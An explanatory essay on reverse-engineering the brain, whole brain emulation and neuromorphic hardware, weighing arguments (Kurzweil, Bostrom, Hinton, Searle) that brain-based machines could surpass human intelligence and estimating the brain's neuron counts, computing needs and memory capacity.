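# Reverse-engineering the brain and neuromorphic computing as routes to machines more intelligent than humans

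## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a brain?

Reverse-engineering the brain means working out, from a brain's structure and activity, how it produces intelligent behaviour, well enough to build something that works the same way. Many neuroscientists want to do this for its own sake or to treat disease. Some scientists and futurists also expect that once people understand or copy the brain's circuits, machines built on them will exceed human intelligence, because electronic hardware is faster than nervous tissue, stores more and allows exact copies.

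Whether that follows depends a good deal on what gets built. "Reverse-engineering a brain" can mean at least three different projects, and distinguishing them requires a little neuroscience.

### Neurons, synapses and their numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. Branching fibres called dendrites bring signals in, and a single long fibre, the axon, carries them away. *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*, by Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues, describes how a neuron fires in terms of voltage. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside (−70 mV), and incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. Only if it rises past a threshold, typically about −55 mV, do channels in the cell's membrane open and let positive ions rush in, which drives the voltage up to about +40 mV before it falls back. This brief pulse, called a spike, travels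 along the axon to other neurons. The average neuron fires one to five times a second, which is slow by electronic standards.

A spike reaches the next neuron through a synapse. At most synapses, the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and the strength changes with experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think learning and memory depend on it. In one well-studied form, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens when it fires just after.

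The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, and it handles much of perception, language and planning. In humans, nearly all of it is neocortex, which has six layers.

Textbooks and papers usually give 86 billion as the number of neurons in the human brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that number to a 2009 count by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group, which covered four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. A sample of four leaves the average uncertain, and Goriely calculates a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found, by Roberto Lent's group, applied the same technique to five women aged 71 to 84 and implies an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for the difference between the two counts. So 86 billion is a reasonable but rough figure. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts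 about 16 billion of those neurons in the cortex, though the averages in the three studies it compares range from 10 to 21 billion.

The lower end of the usual estimate for synapses in the human brain, 10^14 to 10^15, has better support than the upper end. The best-documented count comes from *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), which used an electron microscope to count synapses in small blocks of tissue from five young men's brains. Multiplying the density by the volume of the neocortex gave an average of 164 trillion, or 1.64 × 10^14. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives nearly the same number, 0.15 quadrillion. For the whole brain, the research group AI Impacts estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 and notes that the wider range is repeated without a citation. Higher figures tend to be poorly supported. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*,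 an entry in a Harvard database of biological quantities, lists 3.6 × 10^14 based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but adds that this per-neuron figure does not appear in the source cited for it. A few hundred trillion is about as much as the counts support.

### Three projects under one name

The first project is to copy a brain in software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan to scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it. This requires a complete list of the brain's neurons and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes state, but not a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom think someone could know all the components and their interactions without understanding how these produce intelligence. They concede that builders would need some functional understanding, if only to know which data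 matter and whether the model is working. A successful emulation would behave like a member of the species or, by a more demanding standard, like the individual whose brain was scanned, with most of that individual's memories and skills.

A researcher can also try to learn how the brain solves a problem and then write a new algorithm that solves it the same way, without copying the biology. This requires almost the opposite kind of knowledge. The researcher can do without a complete wiring diagram but has to know what a circuit computes and which of its features matter for that computation. Engineers can put the resulting technique into any AI system, and it contains nobody's memories. Aeroplanes are the standard comparison. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, points out that they fly with jet engines and a metal frame, without a bird's feathers or muscles, and places today's large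 language models in the same class because they reproduce some human behaviour with an architecture unlike the brain's.

Schons would like researchers to use brain emulations to study nature's solutions so that engineers can apply them elsewhere. That may work, but Sandberg and Bostrom's reasoning implies that a working copy could be nearly as opaque as the original, so copying a brain would not by itself reveal the principles by which it works.

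Neuromorphic computing borrows from the brain to design hardware. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, coined the word "neuromorphic" for electronic circuits modelled on nervous tissue, and in the 1980s built analog circuits that behaved like neurons and synapses. Designers in this tradition copy general features of the brain by putting memory next to processing, running many simple units in parallel, and sending signals only when something happens. They need to know how nervous tissue organises its work, but not how any particular brain is wired. Gebregiorgis and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute which technologies count as neuromorphic, and describe reaching the brain's energy performance as one of the field's main aims. The result is a computer, possibly a very efficient one, but somebody still has to supply the network that runs on it.

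People who argue about "brain-based AI" often confuse these. A fast, energy-efficient chip is not evidence that anyone can copy a brain, and a perfect map of a fly's neurons does not provide an algorithm.

### Simulation and emulation

The copying project depends on a distinction that everyday speech blurs. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of description. They also give a stricter version. Take a system whose state x changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state through g:

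x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

No brain model could meet this standard exactly. Networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves as the original might well have.

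*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns to imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a great many different inner workings fit the same text.

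In this usage, a model with the right kind of internal workings can be called an "emulation" even if it predicts badly. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure. They also reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original brain's neurons, since researchers have used the term for much less complete models.

### How much detail a model keeps

Neither definition specifies the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The top level consists of whole functional modules of the kind that classic AI programs use. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and currents, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in the cell. The bottom level is quantum mechanics. A modeller working at a lower level needs less understanding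 and more computing power, because atoms obey well-known laws but are very numerous.

An emulation can leave out the brain's finer detail only if there is what physicists call scale separation, meaning that larger-scale behaviour does not depend on that detail. A computer's logic operations can be reproduced without modelling the currents in each transistor, whereas in a turbulent fluid the small eddies affect the whole flow. Nobody has shown which case the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no level of detail is separable in this way. An informal poll of a few invited experts at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, though two participants suspected that early emulations would have to go down to 8 or 9. These were guesses, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the question among the field's central unresolved problems.

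For single neurons, the common choices look like this, with costs as Zanichelli and colleagues give them in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

| Model | What it tracks | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One variable, the membrane voltage | 4–40 operations per millisecond |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and a recovery variable | 10–40 per millisecond if run coarsely, hundreds or thousands for accuracy |
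| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage and the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels | A few hundred to well over a thousand per millisecond |
| Multi-compartment | Often Hodgkin–Huxley equations for each piece of the cell, from two pieces to thousands | Grows with the number of pieces |
| Molecular dynamics | Individual atoms | So high that runs usually cover less than a microsecond |

Each more detailed kind of model captures something the simpler ones miss. Izhikevich's model can fire in bursts, which the simplest model cannot. The equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from experiments on the squid's giant axon reproduce the shape of a spike. Dividing the modeled neuron into compartments lets one branch of a dendrite respond on its own before the cell body does. Simulating a whole neuron with molecular dynamics is not feasible for any useful length of time, so the method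 will probably supply numbers for the coarser models instead.

Synapses can also be modelled at different levels of detail. A modeller can treat each one as a fixed weight, give it a response that rises and fades, or add the changes that come with use. Uncertainty about how much detail neurons and synapses need is why Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Disputes over cell counts make little difference by comparison.

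### One model neuron, worked through

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the workhorse of large brain models and of many neuromorphic chips. It treats the membrane as a simple electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I(t)

If V reaches V_threshold, the neuron spikes and V returns to V_reset.

V is the membrane voltage and I(t) is the incoming current. R is the membrane's resistance, and τ (tau) is a time constant that sets how fast charge leaks away. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away. With no input, any excess over the resting voltage shrinks to e^(−t/τ) of its starting value after t milliseconds.

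In this example, the neuron rests and resets at −70 mV and has a threshold of −55 mV, so its voltage must rise by 15 mV for it to fire. We set τ to 20 milliseconds and assume that each excitatory input instantly raises the voltage by 7 mV. Three inputs arrive 5 milliseconds apart.

The first input takes the voltage to −63 mV. By the time the second arrives, the voltage has leaked to about −64.5 mV, and the input lifts it to −57.5 mV. It leaks again, to −60.3 mV, and the third input would carry it to −53.3 mV, which is past the threshold, so the neuron spikes and resets.

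If the same three inputs arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the voltage peaks at −63, −60.4 and −59.5 mV, and the neuron does not spike. Even an endless train of inputs at that spacing would not make it spike, because the leak cancels the gains and the peaks level off near −58.9 mV. The neuron also stays silent if the inputs keep the fast spacing but one inhibitory input lowers the voltage by 5 mV at 7 milliseconds, because the third excitatory input then raises the voltage only to −57.6 mV.

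So even this crude unit responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their number. It has no dendrites or ion channels, and its spike is an event with no shape.

### What the optimistic argument has to assume

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind copying a brain. Among them are that a computer can reproduce whatever brain activity matters for behaviour, that scale separation holds somewhere, and that a buildable machine could run the result. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, likewise begins by granting that powerful enough computers could in principle do the brain's cognitive work, and then asks how powerful. Neither starting point gets anyone past human intelligence, since a perfect copy of a person is exactly as clever as the person. The full argument needs four premises:

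1. The brain's capacity is within reach of hardware that people can build and afford to run.
2. People can obtain the brain's design, either as a detailed map or as a set of principles.
3. The design still works outside biology, in software or on a chip.
4. Engineers, or the machine itself, can improve the result beyond the original.

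## Why would a machine built on the brain's design outdo the brain?

People who expect a copied brain to outdo the original usually attribute the extra intelligence to the hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a surgeon moving a patient's mind into a computer piece by piece. The mind's design would stay the same, but the patient could then think perhaps a thousand times faster and keep backup copies.

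The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). People were then much better than computers at recognising patterns, while computers were faster, remembered exactly and could pass knowledge to one another directly. He argued that a machine with human pattern recognition would have all of these abilities. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) adds that such a machine could also be larger than the brain. It describes the neocortex as some 300 million pattern recognisers of about a hundred neurons each, and says a computer could have more because it would not have to fit inside a skull. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps this view and expects people to extend their own neocortex by connecting it to computers in the cloud.

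Kurzweil's confidence rests largely on the growth of computing power. The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in 1999, quotes him as counting about thirty-two doublings of computer speed and capacity since the 1940s, a factor of roughly four billion. But Kurzweil thought builders would also need "the complete set of unifying formulas that underlie intelligence", and he expected people to finish finding them within a few decades.

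Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a machine could be more intelligent than humans. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. Bostrom thinks any one of them could eventually build the other two. Better hardware would fairly directly let a copied brain run faster and in greater numbers, but it is much less obvious how it would make each copy smarter.

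### How much faster?

Bostrom compares a neuron's peak rate of about 200 spikes a second with a processor running at two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. It is tempting to conclude that a copied brain would think ten million times faster. That doesn't follow, because the brain's billions of neurons work at the same time, and a computer has to share out its cycles among all of them. What matters is the total amount of computation:

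speed-up = computing power available ÷ computing power needed to run in real time

If an emulation needs 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) to keep pace with a living brain, a machine with 10^18 FLOP/s can run it a thousand times faster than the brain. If the emulation needs 10^18, the same machine only keeps pace, and if it needs 10^21, the machine takes almost 17 minutes to emulate one second of thought. Published estimates of the requirement differ by far more than these three figures do, so nobody can currently say whether an early emulation would be faster or slower than a person.

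Running a mind faster and running more minds also use the same hardware. If one mind at normal speed requires 10^15 FLOP/s, a 10^18 FLOP/s machine can run one mind a thousand times faster or a thousand minds at normal speed, but not both.

Communication time also limits the speed-up. At a thousandfold speed-up, the machine has one microsecond to compute each millisecond of brain time and deliver the resulting spikes. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so even a large computer might be fast enough. At a millionfold speed-up, the machine has one nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. The brain's delays help somewhat, since a spike can take several milliseconds to cross from one region to another and the machine can use that time. Still, a millionfold speed-up would require very compact hardware, however many processors the machine had.

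### What a faster mind could do

A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain but was otherwise the same would get through a year of thinking in just under nine hours. It could read a long book in under a minute and would be formidable at mathematics, programming or planning. But a colleague who took a minute to reply would seem to take nearly 17 hours, and a laboratory culture that needed a week to grow would seem to take 19 years. Where progress depends on experiments or on other people, the mind would spend most of its extra time waiting, unless it could replace the experiment with a calculation.

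Some problems might also stay out of reach however long the mind worked on them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. The same question applies to human minds and the problems beyond their present reach.

A faster chess computer can play better by looking further ahead, but each extra move takes much more computation. According to Searle, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second and typically looked twelve moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Its programmers had also written a scoring function, reportedly with about 8,000 factors, to judge the positions at the end of each line. In Searle's illustration, a player has eight possible moves at each turn. Looking one move further then takes eight times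 as much work, so a thousandfold speed-up adds only about three moves (8³ is 512 and 8⁴ is 4,096). Better judgement about which moves to ignore can improve play more than such a speed-up.

On the other hand, researchers have underestimated the value of more computing power before. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, recalls in an interview for Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits* that his field once expected computers to become perhaps a hundred times faster, but they became something like a billion times faster. Researchers had spent years inventing clever ways around problems that more data and computation would have solved. Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever kept saying that bigger networks would work better. Hinton thought this "a bit of a copout" and now says that Sutskever was basically right. This is good evidence that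 more computing can produce new abilities. But researchers used the extra computing to train larger networks on more data, which changes the mind itself, so a sped-up copy of a fixed brain would not get the same benefit.

### Would the copy remember better?

Kurzweil's claim about accurate memory has a similar problem. A computer can retrieve a file without error, but an emulated brain would store its memories in simulated synapses rather than files. If the emulation were faithful, it would forget and misremember as the original did.

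Artificial neural networks have this problem too. In a *New Yorker* profile, Hinton compares chatbots' inventions to the testimony of John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who described White House conversations before he knew that tapes of them existed. Dean got the gist right but many of the details wrong. According to Hinton, people and networks both rebuild a memory from connection strengths each time they recall it, so recalling and inventing are the same process. A brain-like machine could consult an ordinary database, as a person with a laptop can, though the machine's link to it could be much faster.

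### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton has made the most detailed case that machines could outdo the brain by sharing knowledge. In the abstract of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he argues that identical digital copies can study different data and combine what they learn. He adds that they can use backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, which may be a better way of learning than the brain's. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

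The pooling works like this. Engineers load the same network onto N machines and give each machine different data. Each copy works out how it would like to change every connection strength, or weight, to reduce its errors. The machines then average these proposed changes, and every copy applies the result:

new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_N) ÷ N

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model. Training on separate data would raise it by 0.04 in one copy and lower it by 0.01 in the other. The average change is an increase of 0.015, so both copies move to 0.515 and remain identical. In ordinary gradient descent, with equal amounts of data on each machine, a single machine would take the same step after processing all the data. AI companies already train large models this way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton gives this as the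 reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring and one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another's head. A teacher produces sentences, and the student has to work out what changes to make. Hinton likes to compare the two channels in bits. In a podcast quotation reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits. A sentence carries about 100 bits, in the version of the argument summarised by Stellar Moments, so the ratio would be:

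10^12 ÷ 10^2 = 10^10, or ten billion

In that summary, the copies share only a billion bits, which makes the ratio ten million. In the abstract of his 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol, the figure is "millions of times". These figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

They also measure how much storage the proposed changes fill, rather than how much new information they contain. Suppose one copy has just read a thousand sentences of 100 bits each, and so has taken in at most 100,000 bits. Its proposed changes may fill a trillion bits of storage, but they are calculated in a fixed way from those sentences and from weights that every copy already has, so they can't contain more than 100,000 bits of new information. The other copies could have reached the same changes by reading the sentences themselves, and averaging saves them from having to do so.

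Copies of a network would avoid a great deal of repeated learning by sharing what each one learns. If ten thousand copies each read a different book, each would end up much as if it had read them all, whereas ten thousand people who did the same would have read only one book each. The advantage grows with the number of copies, but the owner has to pay for the hardware to run each one.

*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, objects that Hinton gives the public a misleading picture. Chatbots in use do not update their weights as they talk to people. They seem to learn from a conversation because the software stores the text and refers back to it. Two machines also do not compute exactly the same thing, because of small differences in rounding and scheduling. And one copy's update may raise a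 weight that another copy's update would lower.

Hinton's argument is stronger on the last two points. Training constantly produces differences between the copies' weights, and the method resolves them by averaging. Training also tolerates small rounding errors. But the objection about chatbots in use is correct, and it matters for Hinton's image of ten thousand people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Such sharing happens mostly in training runs that engineers set up, where the copies are resynchronized every time.

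It is also unknown whether copied brains could combine what they have learned. Two emulations of one person could start out identical, but a month of different experiences would change their synapses in different ways. Nobody has shown that averaging those synapses would produce someone with both sets of memories rather than a damaged brain. An emulation clearly could be duplicated, though, so the owner of the hardware could train one excellent engineer and run a thousand copies. That is a route to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, although the copies would have to talk to each other much as people do.

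### Does backpropagation learn better than the brain?

Hinton also infers that chatbots have a much better way than the brain of getting knowledge into their connections. In a television interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, he says that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain about a hundred trillion, yet the chatbots store far more knowledge. If a chatbot stores a thousand times as much with a hundredth of the connections, it stores 100,000 times as much per connection.

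Two differences between brains and chatbots weaken Hinton's inference. A brain uses its connections to see, walk and handle objects as well as to recall facts, so counting facts favours the chatbot. The chatbot has also read far more. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, questioned Hinton's argument because people learn from far less data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for twenty years would reach about 220 million. An algorithm that needs tens of thousands of times more text may be worse than the brain at learning from few examples, even if it is better at storing knowledge in few connections.

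Hinton gave a reply at a panel discussion recorded by CBMM (2023), a centre for research on brains and machines at MIT. He argued that people used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that started out knowing nothing, and that the gap is much smaller when the undergraduate and a large language model each get a few examples of the same unfamiliar task. On this view, people learn quickly because they already know so much, and a machine can have rich prior knowledge too.

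That answers part of the objection, because it shows that a trained network can learn quickly. But the network first had to train on trillions of words to gain that ability. And when it learns from a few examples in a prompt, its weights don't change, so it isn't using backpropagation then.

A further problem, which Hinton acknowledges, is that nobody knows what the brain's learning algorithm is. In the Sana interview, he says he believes the brain obtains gradients, meaning information about which way each connection should change to reduce error. He calls it "a big open question" whether the brain does this through an approximate version of backpropagation or a quite different method. This makes it hard to be confident that backpropagation is better than the brain's method.

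Hinton told the CBMM panel that for fifty years he had thought making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but that he no longer really believed it. He suggested that digital intelligence is probably just a better form, one that could not evolve because it uses too much energy. If he is right, that supports the prediction that machines will overtake people, but it also removes much of the reason to build them on the brain's design.

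### Mortal computation

Hinton reached this view while trying to build something more like a brain. In his last years at Google, he wanted to run large language models on analogue hardware, in which a physical property of each device, such as how well it conducts current, serves as a weight. He hoped to cut the power required from about a megawatt to the roughly 30 watts a brain uses, but by his own account he never got the approach to work.

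Digital circuits use enough power, and are made precisely enough, that two chips given the same program produce the same result. Cheap analogue devices all differ slightly. A learning algorithm can cope with these differences, and even exploit them, by finding weights that suit one particular chip. But those weights won't work on any other chip, and when the chip fails, what it learned is lost. Hinton called this "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, a learning method he designed with such hardware in mind. A replacement chip can learn only by imitating the old one's outputs. Hinton says in the profile that Scanlan annotated that each machine would have to "go to school".

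So two of the advantages that people hope to get from brain-based machines conflict. Analogue hardware offers the brain's low energy use but doesn't allow exact copying, so it loses the pooling of what copies learn, which Hinton considers the machine's greatest strength. Digital hardware allows both copying and pooling but uses more electricity. Hinton also found that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet known for analogue hardware, so the low-power machine may also learn less well.

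This conflict is real but doesn't affect every brain-inspired chip. Many neuromorphic chips are digital, so engineers can still copy their weights exactly. Engineers could also train a network digitally and then transfer it to analogue chips, adjusting each chip for its own errors. Both approaches would give up some of the savings. How much the conflict matters depends on how much of the brain's efficiency comes from analogue physics rather than from the way it organises its work.

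### Searle's objection

Searle thinks all of this misses the point. He grants, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power and what computers will do with it, but denies that the machines would understand anything.

Searle adapts his Chinese Room argument to chess. A man who doesn't know the game sits in a room and receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks them up in a rule book and passes other symbols back. If the book is good enough, he wins, and people outside conclude that he understands chess. He doesn't, and Searle argues that a computer running the same rules doesn't either. Simulating a brain in detail wouldn't help, in his view. A perfect simulation of a stomach does not digest pizza, and Searle sees no more reason to think that a simulated brain would be conscious. He applies this even to an emulation, which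 he considers only software manipulating symbols.

One reply is that the claim concerns performance. A machine that proves more theorems and designs better drugs than any person has outdone people at those tasks, whether or not it understands them. Searle accepts this. He says it is legitimate in one sense to call a chess program more intelligent than Kasparov, because "it can produce better results", and he objects only when people treat that as intelligence in the psychological sense. His argument therefore does not undermine Bostrom's three forms as descriptions of what a system can do. It is a much stronger objection to Kurzweil's hope that people will survive by moving into computers, because there it matters a great deal whether anyone is conscious afterwards.

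Hinton also disagrees with Searle about machine minds. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he says current models are already conscious, and points out that researchers describe chatbots as "aware" of being tested. Critics answer that a model can detect a test without experiencing anything. Whether the machines are conscious doesn't affect how well they perform.

One part of Searle's review bears on performance: his argument that the builders of an artificial brain would first have to find out how the brain works. He had no objection in principle to such a machine, provided it reproduced the causal powers of a real brain, as an artificial heart does those of a real heart. But he thought neuroscience was still in its infancy, and he wrote that faster chips would not supply the missing knowledge. Kurzweil's argument also depends on that knowledge, because his machine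 gets its advantages by adding speed and memory to human pattern recognition, which its builders would first have to reproduce.

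## How much can a brain store, and do machines store more?

Kurzweil counted better memory among the advantages of a brain-like machine. Checking that claim requires an estimate of how much a brain stores. Published figures range from about 125 megabytes to 2.5 petabytes, a factor of twenty million, mainly because they are estimates of different things.

Storage capacity is measured in bits, and eight bits make a byte. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely possibilities, and n bits can distinguish among 2^n. A synapse that could only be weak or strong would hold at most one bit, and one with 16 distinguishable strengths would hold at most four.

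### Bits per synapse

Synapses are so noisy that one spike reveals little about a synapse's strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found an indirect way to estimate how finely the brain adjusts that strength. They used electron-microscope reconstructions of tissue from three adult rats' hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories of facts and events. Nearly all the synapses they studied sat on dendritic spines, tiny knobs on a dendrite. Spines with larger heads tend to have stronger synapses.

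Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so they have nearly the same history. If experience sets synaptic strength precisely, the two spines should be the same size. Bartol and colleagues found 17 such pairs, and the spine heads matched closely, with a typical mismatch (the standard deviation of a pair divided by its mean) of 8.3%. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the mismatch was 39%, and the spines were no more alike than spines paired at random.

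Head volumes varied sixtyfold from the smallest to the largest. The researchers then asked how many sizes would fit in that range if an observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. For that threshold, the calculation is:

ratio between neighbouring sizes = 1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 ≈ 1.17

number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26

bits = log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7

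Seventeen pairs from one part of the rat brain is a small sample, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact mismatch. If the true mismatch were twice as large, there would still be 14 distinguishable sizes, or 3.8 bits. A bigger problem is that log₂ 26 is the correct number of bits only if all 26 sizes are equally common, and small spines are much more common than large ones.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, accounted for how often each spine size occurs. They used published measurements from several mammals, including humans, to calculate the Shannon entropy of the sizes, which falls when some sizes are rare. They found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine in volumes and surface areas, equivalent to between four and ten equally common sizes. Cortex has about 5 × 10^11 synapses per cubic centimetre, so they estimate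 that each cubic centimetre holds 1 to 1.5 × 10^12 bits, or roughly 125 to 190 gigabytes. These figures depend on how much a spine's size is assumed to fluctuate by chance. Changing the assumed noise by half can change the entropy by as much as 40%.

Entropy measures variety, and a feature can vary without recording anything. Karbowski and Urban found more entropy in the lengths of spines than in their volumes. But in the pairs that Bartol and colleagues examined, the spines' neck lengths did not match. If two synapses with the same history can have quite different necks, neck length is a poor record of that history, however much it varies.

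### From one synapse to a whole brain

At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses would hold about 59 terabytes, and 10^15 would hold about 590 terabytes. AI Impacts' estimate of the number of synapses gives a total between 106 and 188 terabytes.

This arithmetic treats every synapse in the human brain like an excitatory synapse in a rat's hippocampus, which is unlikely to be right. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where Karbowski and Urban found that spines are unusually uniform and have only 35 to 45% of the entropy possible for their average size.

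*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* reaches a similar total by a different method. It counts 5 to 10 bits per synapse, covering both the choice of which neurons to connect and the strength of the connection, then divides by ten for redundancy. With 10^15 synapses, this gives about 10^15 bits, or a little over 100 terabytes. The division by ten is only a plausible allowance, and the available counts support fewer than 10^15 synapses.

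The popular figure of 2.5 petabytes has much weaker support. It seems to go back to a 2010 column in *Scientific American Mind* by Paul Reber, a psychologist at Northwestern University. Reber started from about a billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, or a trillion connections in total. He argued that because each neuron helps with many memories, the brain's capacity grows exponentially to something like 2.5 petabytes, enough for three million hours of television. He did not show how he got from a trillion connections to 2.5 petabytes.

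These numbers are inconsistent. A capacity of 2.5 petabytes is 2 × 10^16 bits, so each of Reber's trillion connections would have to hold 20,000 bits. Even 10^14 synapses would need to hold 200 bits each, over forty times what Bartol and colleagues estimated. The appeal to exponential growth doesn't resolve this. A thousand two-state synapses can be arranged in 2^1000 ways, but specifying one arrangement takes only a thousand bits. Combining neurons exponentially increases the number of possible patterns, but the information the brain holds grows far more slowly.

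Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculates that a list of every synapse in a human brain would fill about 6 petabytes, assuming 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each. Identification numbers alone take 14 bytes per synapse. The 6-petabyte figure is the size of a file describing the brain and doesn't indicate how much the person remembers.

### What a network can retrieve

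A neuron receives the combined input of thousands of synapses, so it can't measure them one at a time as an anatomist measures spines. Each memory is also spread over many synapses, and each synapse contributes to many memories, so the memories interfere with one another. Even if a synapse has 26 distinguishable strengths, the network may retrieve much less than 4.7 bits from it.

Alemi (2015), in *An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity*, describes how large the gap can be. An ideal observer with direct access to a noiseless synapse could read log₂ L bits from it if it had L states, and an unlimited number if its strength varied continuously. But in a conventional network that recalls patterns of activity through its own connections, the maximum is 2 bits per synapse, even with continuous strengths. Simple learning rules fall well short of that. John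 Hopfield's classic model with N neurons can store about 0.138N random patterns of N bits each. Since it has about N² connections, that comes to:

0.138N × N ÷ N² = 0.138 bits per connection

A synapse with only two possible strengths can store at most one bit. *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (2007) reports a capacity surprisingly close to that limit, 0.83 bits per synapse, for a neuron that sorts random inputs into two classes. But researchers got that figure by having a computer try every combination of strengths. A brain has to learn as it goes along, and it usually can't keep a complete list of what it has to memorise.

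Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, modelled this more realistic case. Their model neuron receives a stream of random patterns, adjusts its synapses after each one, and later has to recognise which patterns it has seen. Each synapse stored at most about 0.11 bits, whether it had two states or a continuous range of strengths with no limit. When the neuron had many synapses, giving each one more states helped up to a point, but the total information in that case grew only with the square root of the number of synapses. A neuron that had to give a particular response to each pattern stored two to four times as much.

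In *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, Feng and Brunel (2021) similarly found that whole networks store about as much with discrete synapses as with continuous ones. So whether a real synapse has two strengths or 26 probably matters much less for memory than the anatomical estimates suggest.

Real networks might also store less than the theoretical limits because they are too small. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, found that simulated networks of tens of thousands of neurons had 20 to 40% of the capacity that theory predicts for an infinitely large network.

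However, most of these models have fixed wiring, while brains grow new synapses and remove old ones. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the effect with a network of 49 synapses, only 28 of which are used by its memories. Removing the other 21 leaves recall unchanged, so the network stores 75% more information per synapse. A sparsely connected network that can also grow synapses where its memories need them can store far more per synapse than it could by changing synaptic strengths alone.

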